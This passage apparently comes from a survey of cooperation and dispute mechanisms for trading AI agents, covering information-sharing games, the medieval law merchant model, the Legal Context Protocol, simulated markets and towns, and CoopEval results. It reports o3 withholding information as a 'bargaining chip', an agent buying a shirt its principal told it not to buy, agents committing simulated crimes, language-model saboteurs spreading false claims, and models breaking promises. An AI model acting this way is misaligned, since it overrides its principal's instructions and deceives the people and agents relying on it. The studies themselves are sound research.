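| Model | Original game | System makes requests | System answers requests | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing |
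|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

When the system answered its requests, o3 rose from 17 to 95 percent, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 answered them, o3 reached only 15 percent. GPT-4.1-mini had a different problem, reaching only 14 percent even when every request succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking.

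The agents' private reasoning also suggests that o3 withheld information deliberately. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 entries for phrases about withholding or bargaining and found them in 39 percent of o3's entries and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may rationalise its choices rather than cause them.

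They also classify o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence is much weaker. Its output fell from 50 to 17 percent when the system made requests automatically, which should have made the game easier. It submitted only 61 percent of the tasks it was ready to submit, down from 95 percent, and reluctance to share doesn't explain why an agent would leave its own finished work unsubmitted. Phrases about withholding or bargaining appeared in only 0.1 percent of its reasoning. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed it.

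### Instructions, bonuses and automatic sharing

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, to 49 percent, while explicit instructions raised it to 31 percent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that instructions help models that lack competence and bonuses help those that won't cooperate. But GPT-5-mini, which they consider unwilling, gained more from the instructions than from the bonus, and so did o3-mini. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the least competent, still reached only 10 percent with instructions. The researchers tested only one size of bonus, so it isn't clear whether the incentive itself changed the models' behaviour or mentioning a reward for sharing was enough.

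A further test hid the other agents' revenues, the public notices and each agent's own earlier reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini roughly doubled its output, a larger gain than it got from instructions or the bonus, while Claude Sonnet 4's average fell by 15 percent. The test hid all three kinds of information at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. Adding more agents didn't reliably help either. Doubling their number to 20 roughly doubled the attainable output, but DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks than it had with ten.

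An open channel was therefore not enough for these models, even with a directory, free messages and a shared goal. A rule that the system answers every request made up for o3's unwillingness to cooperate, without any change to the model. The rule did little for GPT-4.1-mini, which still had to work out what to ask for. This supports the view that some failures of cooperation come from the rules rather than a lack of skill, but it also shows that a rule can only help with the part of the job it takes over.

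Automatic sharing is also drastic, because it removes the agent's choice. It was acceptable in the simulated company because the agents lost nothing by sharing and all had the same goal. Two firms that trade datasets would be unlikely to let a protocol give their data to anyone who asked. They would want a condition, such as payment or a comparable dataset in return, and somebody to check that the data they received was usable.

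## Dispute resolution and enforcement

Suppose a buyer finds that the dataset it paid for is junk, and the seller refuses a refund. A state court could seize the seller's property. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked whether a judge without that power could still keep traders honest. They were writing about merchants in medieval Europe, who could cheat at a fair and leave before anyone noticed.

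### The law merchant

In their model, traders meet a new partner in every round and never meet the same one twice. Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody outside a trade can see what happened in it. Everyone therefore cheats, since no future partner will ever find out. Milgrom and colleagues then add a "law merchant", a judge who also keeps records. Each round now has six steps:

1. **Query.** Each trader may pay the law merchant to learn whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
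2. **Trade.** The two traders deal honestly or cheat.
3. **Complaint.** A victim may pay to complain, but only if it made a query first.
4. **Judgment.** The law merchant investigates and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. **Payment.** The cheat decides whether to pay, and nobody can force it to.
6. **Loss of standing.** If the cheat doesn't pay, the law merchant records this permanently and tells anyone who asks.

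Traders who follow the system query every partner, deal honestly with partners who have a clean record and have also made a query, and refuse to deal with anyone else. A cheat that won't pay damages therefore loses all its future business. It will pay as long as the damages are less than that business is worth, so the law merchant doesn't need police. Traders also need very little information, only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment.

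A trader that doesn't query its partner's record can't complain to the law merchant, so its partner will cheat it. This gives even a selfish trader a reason to query, although queries mostly protect other people. The query fees also give the law merchant an income when there are no disputes.

The dataset swap can be used to work out how large damages should be. Honest trade brings each agent 1 unit more than mutual defection, and cheating an honest partner brings another unit. Suppose a query costs 0.1 units and the chance of another round is 0.8. An agent in good standing can then expect four more rounds worth 0.9 units each, or 3.6 units. Damages must be at least 1 unit, or cheating would be more profitable than honest trade. They must also cover the cost of complaining, or victims would have no reason to complain. But they can't exceed 3.6 units, or the cheat would rather give up those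 future rounds than pay.

In general, Milgrom and colleagues prove that the system is an equilibrium if and only if

(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)].

Here *Q* is the cost of a query, *C* the cost of a complaint and *J* the award. Paying an award of *J* costs the cheat *f*(*J*), which may be more than the victim receives. A trader earns 1 from honest trade and α from cheating an honest partner. The discount factor δ measures how much traders value the next round, and has the same effect as the chance of another round. If the condition holds, nobody cheats, so nobody has to pay for a complaint and the only running cost is *Q*.

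The condition is easy to satisfy. In the paper's most extreme example, the system works if δ is at least 0.9, even though cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, queries use up a third of the profits, a complaint costs three times the profit from a deal, and the victim receives only half of any damages paid.

The medieval fairs probably didn't work this way, however. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the historical evidence and found that public institutions enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. This finding doesn't affect the mathematics, but it removes the best-known case in which such a system supposedly worked without a state to enforce it.

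### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Software makes some of the conditions easier to meet. An agent can look up a record at almost no cost and pay damages without physically transporting money.

Identity is a harder problem, because each trader in the model has one name for life. A trader that cheats and can replace its name cheaply will do so instead of paying damages. In the dataset swap, a new name would still have to cost at least 1.25 units to deter cheating, the same as in a reputation system without a judge, so adding a judge doesn't remove the need for lasting identities.

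The model also assumes that a judgment arrives before the cheater trades again. An agent that cheated in four deals at once would gain 4 units, more than the 3.6 units its good standing is worth, so the system needs a limit on simultaneous deals.

Milgrom and colleagues admit that they don't fully account for trade outside a single centre. They point out that smaller fairs had to deal with merchants who cheated there and then returned to Champagne with their rights intact. Agents that trade on many platforms could do the same unless the platforms share their lists of unpaid judgments.

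The hardest condition to meet is that the law merchant always reaches the right verdict. Whether a dataset is junk may depend on what the buyer asked for, what the seller promised and what a reasonable buyer would accept.

### Proving what two agents agreed

People who make a deal usually leave messages, drafts or a signed contract, but two agents may leave only a record of the payment. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue that commerce between agents therefore needs layers for identity, agreement and dispute resolution as well as a working payment layer. David Fisher runs Integra Ledger, which builds legal infrastructure for agents. Bridget McCormack was then chief executive of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that resolves disputes outside the courts.

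When AI agents trade, their agreement can be reduced to a transaction, and a payment doesn't show who bears the risk if the goods fail next month. Each agent may keep its own record of what they negotiated, and if the records differ, nobody can say which one counts. Smart contracts don't solve this, because code can't decide whether a seller used "best efforts".

Fisher and McCormack propose "trust in depth", which combines an identifiable person, a verifiable organisation, a provable agreement and an agent with limited authority. They claim that a bad actor would have to defeat all four layers at once. That seems too optimistic. They themselves mention business email compromise, a fraud that relies almost entirely on the gap between a person and the organisation that person claims to represent, and that causes more than $2.9 billion a year in reported losses in the United States. A seller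 could also pass every check honestly and still send something worthless.

In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for establishing the terms of an agent's transaction. According to the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms before it commits, computes their hash and compares it with the hash that the seller quoted. If they match, the agent can pay, and the hash goes into the payment record. Each side keeps a copy of the terms and, in a dispute, can recompute the hash from it to prove which terms applied, so a seller can't quietly rewrite its refund policy after the sale. The terms can also specify the governing law and where the parties will take a dispute.

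According to the American Arbitration Association, the Legal Context Protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. Payments don't pass through the protocol, and it can't block a bad deal. It improves the evidence available for a judgment but, unlike the law merchant, supplies neither a judge nor a public list of those who haven't paid. A pre-launch draft includes an optional level that connects the terms to escrow and dispute resolution services. The same draft lists AP2 among the commerce protocols that leave dispute resolution to others.

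Others have tried to automate dispute resolution. The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), a draft posted with the IETF, proposed machine-readable procedures for conflicts between agents, but the draft was due to expire in April 2026. The American Arbitration Association has an AI arbitrator, though Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that it handles only two-party construction cases decided on documents alone. Cheap rulings would help a great deal, because victims won't file a complaint that costs more than they could win.

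### An unwanted purchase

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel gives an example of a dispute that current systems handle badly. A principal tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of a valid order from the principal's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

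Suppose the shirt costs $28 and returning it costs $6 in postage. The principal could make three claims, and the retailer might then have one of its own:

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Principal against the bank or card issuer | The agent had no authority to pay | Reversal of the $28 charge |
| Principal against the retailer | The shirt qualifies for return | $28 refund |
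| Principal against the agent's provider | The agent ignored an instruction | $6 postage, plus anything the retailer won't refund |
| Retailer against the agent's provider | The agent placed an unauthorised order and the bank reversed the charge | The retailer's losses |

The first claim is weaker than most people would expect, at least in the United States. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that if consumers give an agent the credentials to pay from their bank account, the law presumes that they authorised the payment, even if the agent did something they never intended. For credit cards, the question is whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority too. But consumers can dispute some credit card purchases of goods, so the principal may be better off having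 paid that way.

Returning the shirt is the simplest remedy, but the principal still loses $6 through somebody else's mistake. The provider should arguably pay, since it had the instruction and was best placed to block the order, but few people would spend an evening pursuing $6. A principal who keeps and wears the shirt may lose even that claim, because agency law lets people ratify (approve afterwards) an act they never authorised. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) raises the same possibility for companies whose agents negotiate contracts.

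Better evidence would settle such cases quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) says an early question in any dispute is whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer gave it, and AP2's signed mandates record that authority. If the shirt purchase had required a mandate, the payment company should have refused it, because the principal never signed one. But many agents use an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for general shopping. The retailer sees a valid token and cannot know what the user told the agent to do that day.

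Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and that the user approve them before the agent starts. A signed record would link the user's account, the agent and the task, and the companies involved would check it before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Fortune notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved, which the shirt case lacks. Records also don't determine who bears a loss. AP2 is meant to give payment networks evidence for establishing liability, but it leaves the liability rules to them.

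### Rollbacks and incident reports

Returning the shirt for a refund is a rollback, which works well because both sides can give back what they received. Rollback is less reliable for data because the buyer can keep a copy. If everyone who complained about a $45 rainfall dataset got a refund, dishonest buyers could get good data for free, so somebody still has to examine each complaint. In the dataset swap, rollback fails completely and the victim needs compensation instead, because it can't recover what it spent preparing real data and the cheat may keep a copy.

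Some payments can't be reversed. Consumer Finance Monitor expects arbitration to become more important as commerce moves towards automated payment in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. A platform could hold each payment for a day to allow time for complaints, but honest sellers would have to wait for their money.

People outside a dispute can learn what went wrong from incident reports. These reports are particularly useful for agents because one faulty model can make the same mistake for thousands of principals, none of whom has lost enough to complain. Five thousand reports of unwanted shirts, for example, would give the provider a clear fault to fix and might support a class action. But victims have little to gain from filing a report. Milgrom and colleagues solved this problem by paying the victim damages. A reporting scheme that pays nothing will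 probably work only if filing takes almost no effort.

### A market with a mediator, a court and fines

These remedies all come after a breach, but a mediator or an escrow service can sometimes prevent one by completing either both sides of a trade or neither. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3.

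There were three goods, with six agents producing each at a cost of 1 per unit. An agent gained 3 from each unit it consumed of a good it couldn't produce, so it had to trade. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other two goods ended the round with 6 − 2 = 4. When an agent received an offer, it could accept, reject, or take the goods and send nothing back. The prompts told agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility. Agents could send private messages to their seven to nine neighbours and public messages to everyone.

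Ng and Shen ran this market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. After round 50 they added programs that always defected, four at first and 16 by the end. Three of the rules matter most here:

- With a **mediator**, agents could hand over a trade for free, and if both did so, neither could defect.
- With a **court**, a victim paid 1 to complain. A guilty defendant paid 5, of which the victim received 3. An invalid complaint cost the complainant another 2.
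- With **sanctions**, any agent could spend 1 unit of its own utility to take 3 from another.

The table gives the average total utility of the original 18 agents.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and add neighbours | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
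| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions | 189 | 685 |

The mediator did best and was the only mechanism under which utility rose steadily as more defectors arrived. The court and the sanctions did much worse than no mechanism. Ng and Shen explain that the filing fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints, and that agents left it to others to pay for sanctions. They conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

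Their explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. A court that nobody uses should have little effect on the market, but the court market was already 35 percent behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed defectors arrived. A victim who won a case also came out 2 units ahead, so it had good reason to complain. Perhaps the extra options distracted the agents, or perhaps this run went badly.

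The comparison was also biased against punishment, because the added defectors were programmed to defect whatever happened to them. No fine could change their behaviour, whereas a mediator doesn't need to change anyone's.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so luck may have affected the results. In a later test, they replaced the programmed defectors with language-model saboteurs and improved the saboteurs' instructions over six versions. With the last version, the saboteurs cited real trades and added false claims about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. This reduced utility under the mediator by 13.3 percent, but the first version increased it by 14 percent. If an attack can appear to help by that much, the mediator's 15 percent lead over its nearest rival could be due to chance. Its 83 percent lead over the court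 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Contracts also did worse than no mechanism, although they were among the most successful mechanisms in CoopEval. Agents completed 12,563 trades with communication alone but only 2,717 with contracts. They had to propose, review and sign contracts, whereas handing a trade to the mediator took one action. They broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6.

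### Refusal and sanctions in a simulated town

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested prevention and punishment in repeated runs of their rebuilt version of Emergence World, a simulated town where agents running Grok models had previously turned violent. Ten Grok agents could move, talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and reported all 79 main runs.

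In the prevention condition, each action was a signed entry in a record, and a fixed rule blocked any entry that used one of the four crime tools. Agents attempted 124 crimes across the eight runs, and none succeeded. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the design, since the rule blocked every use of those tools. Signing every action without blocking any made no meaningful difference.

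In the punishment condition, crimes went ahead, and victims or witnesses could report them. At first they had to walk to the police station, and they reported only 16 percent of crimes in one version and 4 percent in another. When the researchers let them report from anywhere, both figures rose to about a third. The signed record then proved 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent when proof depended on witnesses.

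Even this didn't make crime unprofitable. An intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about 69 points. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, victims would have had to report more than 38 percent of intimidations (80/210). With witness proof, which succeeded in 48.6 percent of intimidation cases, the threshold rose to 78 percent.

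The sanctions also failed to change the behaviour of the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But 54 of the 57 sanctions went to a single agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and whose reasoning treated being reported as more conflict. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence of whether losses would deter an agent that seeks profit. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes in the runs with certain proof and 28 in the runs with witnesses. That may be a sign of deterrence, but the prompt in the runs with certain proof also told agents that a reported crime "is always proven", and this alone might have changed what they did.

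The law merchant depends on traders who care about their future business. If an agent doesn't respond to penalties, they have to fall on a principal who can reprogram it or switch it off, and nobody in the simulated town had that role.

Prevention also has limits. A rule can detect use of the punch tool, but it can't separate junk from real data when agents send both with the same tool. Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that their rules can't assess what a permitted message means to its reader. When they allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their intimidation quota and moved on to punching, so rules have to cover every harmful action. Strict rules may also block useful work, but the researchers didn't measure this. For commerce, this suggests using software to block violations it can detect in advance, such as a payment above the limit, and leaving poor quality to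 a judge.

### When the operator cheats

In the earlier studies, an honest program checked every action. In the last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them, Organisation C, run the platform. There were no crimes when Organisation C was honest. The researchers then gave it a script for cheating. Organisation C let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents.

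Over five runs, Anchor committed all 71 crimes on Organisation C's side. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, but it upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each time punishing an innocent agent.

The researchers repeated the test with a record that all three organisations kept and checked. An action took effect only if every organisation except its author's accepted it, and a complaint succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's found the crime in the record. Organisation C tried the same cheats for five runs, but there were no crimes and none of its 55 false reports succeeded.

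This result also follows from the design, because Organisation C never had a say over its own agents. The researchers had listed the outcome beforehand as a check on the set-up. The agents' reaction to a corrupt host was less predictable. The honest organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. The researchers had expected victims to stop filing useless complaints or to retaliate.

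The main defence against a corrupt law merchant may not work for AI agents, because it relies on traders withholding business from a judge who mistreats them, and the agents in the simulated town showed no sign of doing anything similar. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. In their equilibrium, the trader refuses because it expects that paying once would lead to endless demands. It also stays away for that round, so the judge loses a fee and gains nothing from the threat. Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to *hide* a real judgment, since the cheat and the judge can share the profits from the next victim.

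The experiment is narrow. Every agent used the same model, each condition had three to five runs, Anchor committed most of the crimes, and no agent could attack the protocol itself. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol they were testing, and all three designed its system of rules, but they published their code and data, which lets others check the results.

The study also tested only one kind of cheating host. If every organisation must accept an action, each can veto it. Organisation C's script never vetoed valid actions, but a real cheat might block a rival's trades until the rival paid. The study didn't test two organisations cheating together either. In a deal between only two firms, the rule would leave A alone to decide its own complaint against B. A couldn't forge B's signature, but it could still falsely claim that B had sent junk data. A shared record therefore needs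 at least one member with no stake in the dispute.

### Choosing who decides

Signed entries and hashes let each side check what the other promised and paid without having to trust the platform's operator. They don't help much in deciding whether a dataset was good enough, so someone has to judge that. The operator shouldn't be the judge if its own agents trade on the platform.

Competition between judges may make rulings fairer. At the Champagne fairs, foreign merchants could often choose between the count's courts and the town's, and the church offered courts as well. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave the courts an incentive to be impartial. The Legal Context Protocol also lets parties choose where to take a dispute, but a seller may publish terms that name its preferred forum, and a buyer's agent may accept them. A seller with thousands of disputes can bring a forum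 far more business than any one buyer, so the forum may have an incentive to favor the seller.

Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports that in November 2026 the AAA asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss a proposed class action accusing it of monopolising consumer arbitration. It argues that the consumers are trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. Buyers' agents could put some pressure on arbitration forums by comparing them before accepting a seller's terms, but they would need published figures on how often each forum rules for the side that chose it.

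## How much cooperation the mechanisms produced in experiments

CoopEval is the main comparison of cooperation mechanisms that keeps the models fixed. Tewolde and colleagues had the same six language models play the same small games, first with no mechanism and then with one mechanism at a time. Contracts and mediators produced most of the cooperation that was possible, repeated play produced a little over half, and reputation records produced much less.

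### The games, the models and the rules

The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, the three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by dropping to 4. Undercutting by 1 is also profitable when both name 4 or both name 3, so two self-interested sellers end up at 2.

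The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (working through a problem before answering). Each model's instructions were to maximise its own total points. The prompt gave the payoffs in full but called the actions "A0" and "A1" and did not name the game, to make it harder for models to repeat textbook answers. At least one model still recognised the prisoner's dilemma.

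Every model played against every other model and against copies of itself, which made 36 pairings in the two-player games and 216 trios in the public goods game. Each combination played three times, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Under *repetition*, the same agents played each other repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. The researchers always ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight, so the results didn't depend on when a game ended by chance. Under *reputation*, agents changed partners every round. A simple record showed what a partner had done in its recent matches, and a fuller one also showed what that partner's opponents had done before meeting it.

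For *mediation* and *contracts*, the agents designed the mechanism themselves. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, then voted for as many proposals as it liked. The software selected the proposal with the most votes and broke ties at random. A mediator proposal specified which action to play for each possible number of delegating agents. A contract attached a payment to each action and took effect only if every agent signed.

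### The results

Tewolde and colleagues put the four games on one scale, where 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the average payoff if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an average of 1.84 points becomes 0.84. Rescaling their results for each game in the same way gives this table:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
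|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The models were identical in both conditions, so the large rise from 0.07 to 0.80 is good evidence that they already had most of the skill they needed to cooperate in these games.

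The scale measures payoffs, which don't always reflect cooperation. In the trust game, the players' combined payoff depends only on whether the investor invests, because a trustee that shares just moves money from itself to the investor. A score of 0.78 therefore means that investors handed over their money 78 percent of the time, but it doesn't measure how many of them got anything back.

The ranking also depends on the choice of games. Almost all the gap between contracts and mediation comes from the public goods game, and repetition beat both in the trust game. The average for repetition has a standard error of 0.14 across the four games, so a different set of games could easily change the order of mechanisms with similar averages.

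The researchers also ran a fifth game, the stag hunt, as a check. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does badly. Neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, so each only needs to be confident that the other will turn up. The ranking of the mechanisms was nearly reversed in this game. The agents averaged 3.67 points with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simple reputation record. Contracts seem worth their complexity when agents are tempted to cheat, but less so when they only need reassurance.

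### Why equally good mechanisms performed so differently

All of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but some make it much easier for agents to get there.

Once everyone has signed a good contract, an agent doesn't need to predict what the others will do. Writing a good contract is the hard part, but because the agents vote on the proposals, only one of them has to manage it. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case. The trust game was harder, and five of the six models wrote a contract that worked only 50 to 67 percent of the time.

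Mediation requires slightly more of agents, because each must understand why it should hand over its choice. Tewolde and colleagues report that the two weakest models often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. If each of three agents independently delegates 80 percent of the time, all three delegate only 51 percent of the time. When one does not delegate, a well-designed mediator defects on behalf of the others.

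When a game is repeated, an agent has to guess how its partners will respond in later rounds. In the public goods game, it also can't punish a free rider without hurting the other contributor, since withholding its unit lowers both players' payoffs equally. Three of the models often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, which gave their partners good reason to defect too.

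Reputation adds the problem of judging strangers. Agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, so bad records had consequences. But good records earned little. Models cooperated *less* with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. That is the opposite of the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model, where an established good name brings better treatment. (Agents lacked a history only at the start, so part of this difference may be a general decline in cooperation over time.)

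### Why a fuller record did not help

In theory, the fuller record should help. Suppose B's record shows that it defected against C. If C was a known cheat, B was enforcing the rules, and punishing B will discourage others from doing the same. Only the fuller record shows what C had done before.

Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or the way they presented it, hurt more than it helped. Their prompts listed matches within matches, and models may handle long histories badly. In further prisoner's dilemma tests, cutting the fuller record from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54.

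The same tests cast doubt on the claim that more information does harm. It seems safer to conclude that the extra information brought no reliable benefit. Across five combinations of record length and continuation probability, the simple record did better in three and the fuller record in two, and about two thirds of the gap between their averages comes from the trust game.

More worryingly, reputation worked better when another round was less likely. With the simple record, the score was 0.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7 and 0.32 at 0.9. Agents that cared about their future business should have scored higher at 0.9. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because a lower probability gives more weight to early rounds, when agents may cooperate more. Still, these figures give little support to the idea that the models protected their reputations for the future benefit.

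Other studies suggest that the form of the record matters. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models a short description of each partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, then had them play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against it. Newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, relied heavily on the description and on how the partner played. The partners followed scripts, so the study doesn't show whether a whole population would have cooperated. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents wrote gossip about one another in ordinary language. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that this gossip could sustain cooperation when agents read others' messages before acting. A readable summary may therefore support cooperation where a raw log of matches fails to, though nobody appears to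 have compared the two directly.

### What happens when better-earning models spread

Principals can switch models, and they will probably prefer those that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary game theory in which strategies that earn more become more common. All six models start with equal shares of the population. Each step multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescales all shares to add up to 1. If one model kept earning 2 points and another kept earning 1, the first would be roughly 150 times as common as the second after 50 steps. In the simulation, however, payoffs change as the shares do, because each model meets the spreading models more often.

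After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 under repetition and 1.00 under both mediation and contracts, because models that cooperated with each other earned the most and displaced the others. With no mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02, as cooperating models lost points to defectors and disappeared. These results fit Trivedi and colleagues' argument that competition spreads cooperation only under the right conditions.

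These near-perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because no model learned or changed its strategy during the simulation. The calculation only reweighted payoffs from games the models had already played, with three runs of each combination. Nobody could introduce a new agent designed to exploit the cooperators, and Tewolde and colleagues leave tests of purpose-built agents to future work. The population also changed, so part of the improvement comes from dropping models that used the mechanism badly. The averages that give every model an equal share are a cleaner test of a mechanism's effect on a fixed set of models. Reputation has no such result, because an agent's payoff there depended on everyone it might meet rather than on a single match-up.

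### Sanctions that agents could avoid

The experimenters decided which mechanism applied in CoopEval, but in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to its common pot. The pot grew by 60 percent, and the members split it equally. In the group with sanctions, a member could then spend a token to give another member one token or to take away three. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

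| Model | Joined the group with sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28% | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 48% | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low (reasoning) | 43% | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
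| o3-mini, high (reasoning) | 70% | 12.6 | 30% |

Reasoning models often stayed out of the group with sanctions and free-rode. One of o1-mini's explanations was that nothing enforced cooperation in the group without sanctions, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. One exception was o3-mini at its medium setting, which always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, although it gave only about half of what it had. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run.

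Joining didn't guarantee a good outcome either. At its high setting, o3-mini joined 70 percent of the time but earned only 37 tokens per round, less than if nobody had contributed. Punishment can lower earnings this far because each token spent on it destroys three more.

CoopEval suggests that reasoning no longer separates models that cooperate from models that defect. With no mechanism, the recent models defected consistently whether or not they used reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave their agents no goal, while CoopEval's prompt told agents to maximise their own points. GPT-4o never free-rode in the first study's game but did so about 80 percent of the time in CoopEval's public goods game. The games differ in other ways too, but CoopEval's prompt is more realistic because an agent working for a principal will usually have a goal.

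Later experiments disagree about whether costly punishment, in which agents give up some of their own payoff to penalise others, helps language models cooperate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no gain in cooperation at any model size and reports that agents punished the wrong targets, though it calls this a secondary observation that needs replication. *Bias Cascade* (2026), however, found that agents used punishment in every run and that final-round contributions were always higher than without it. Sanctions did badly in Ng and Shen's simulated market and did not change the main offender's behaviour in the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt. On balance, costly punishment looks much less dependable than contracts or mediators.

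### Contracts in a richer game

An agent in CoopEval chooses among at most four actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts in a game that also required planning. Two agents crossed a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One started with almost all red chips and the other with almost all blue, so they often needed each other's help. Agents could promise to supply the chip for a partner's later move, but nothing enforced these promises, and the models broke 32 percent of them on average.

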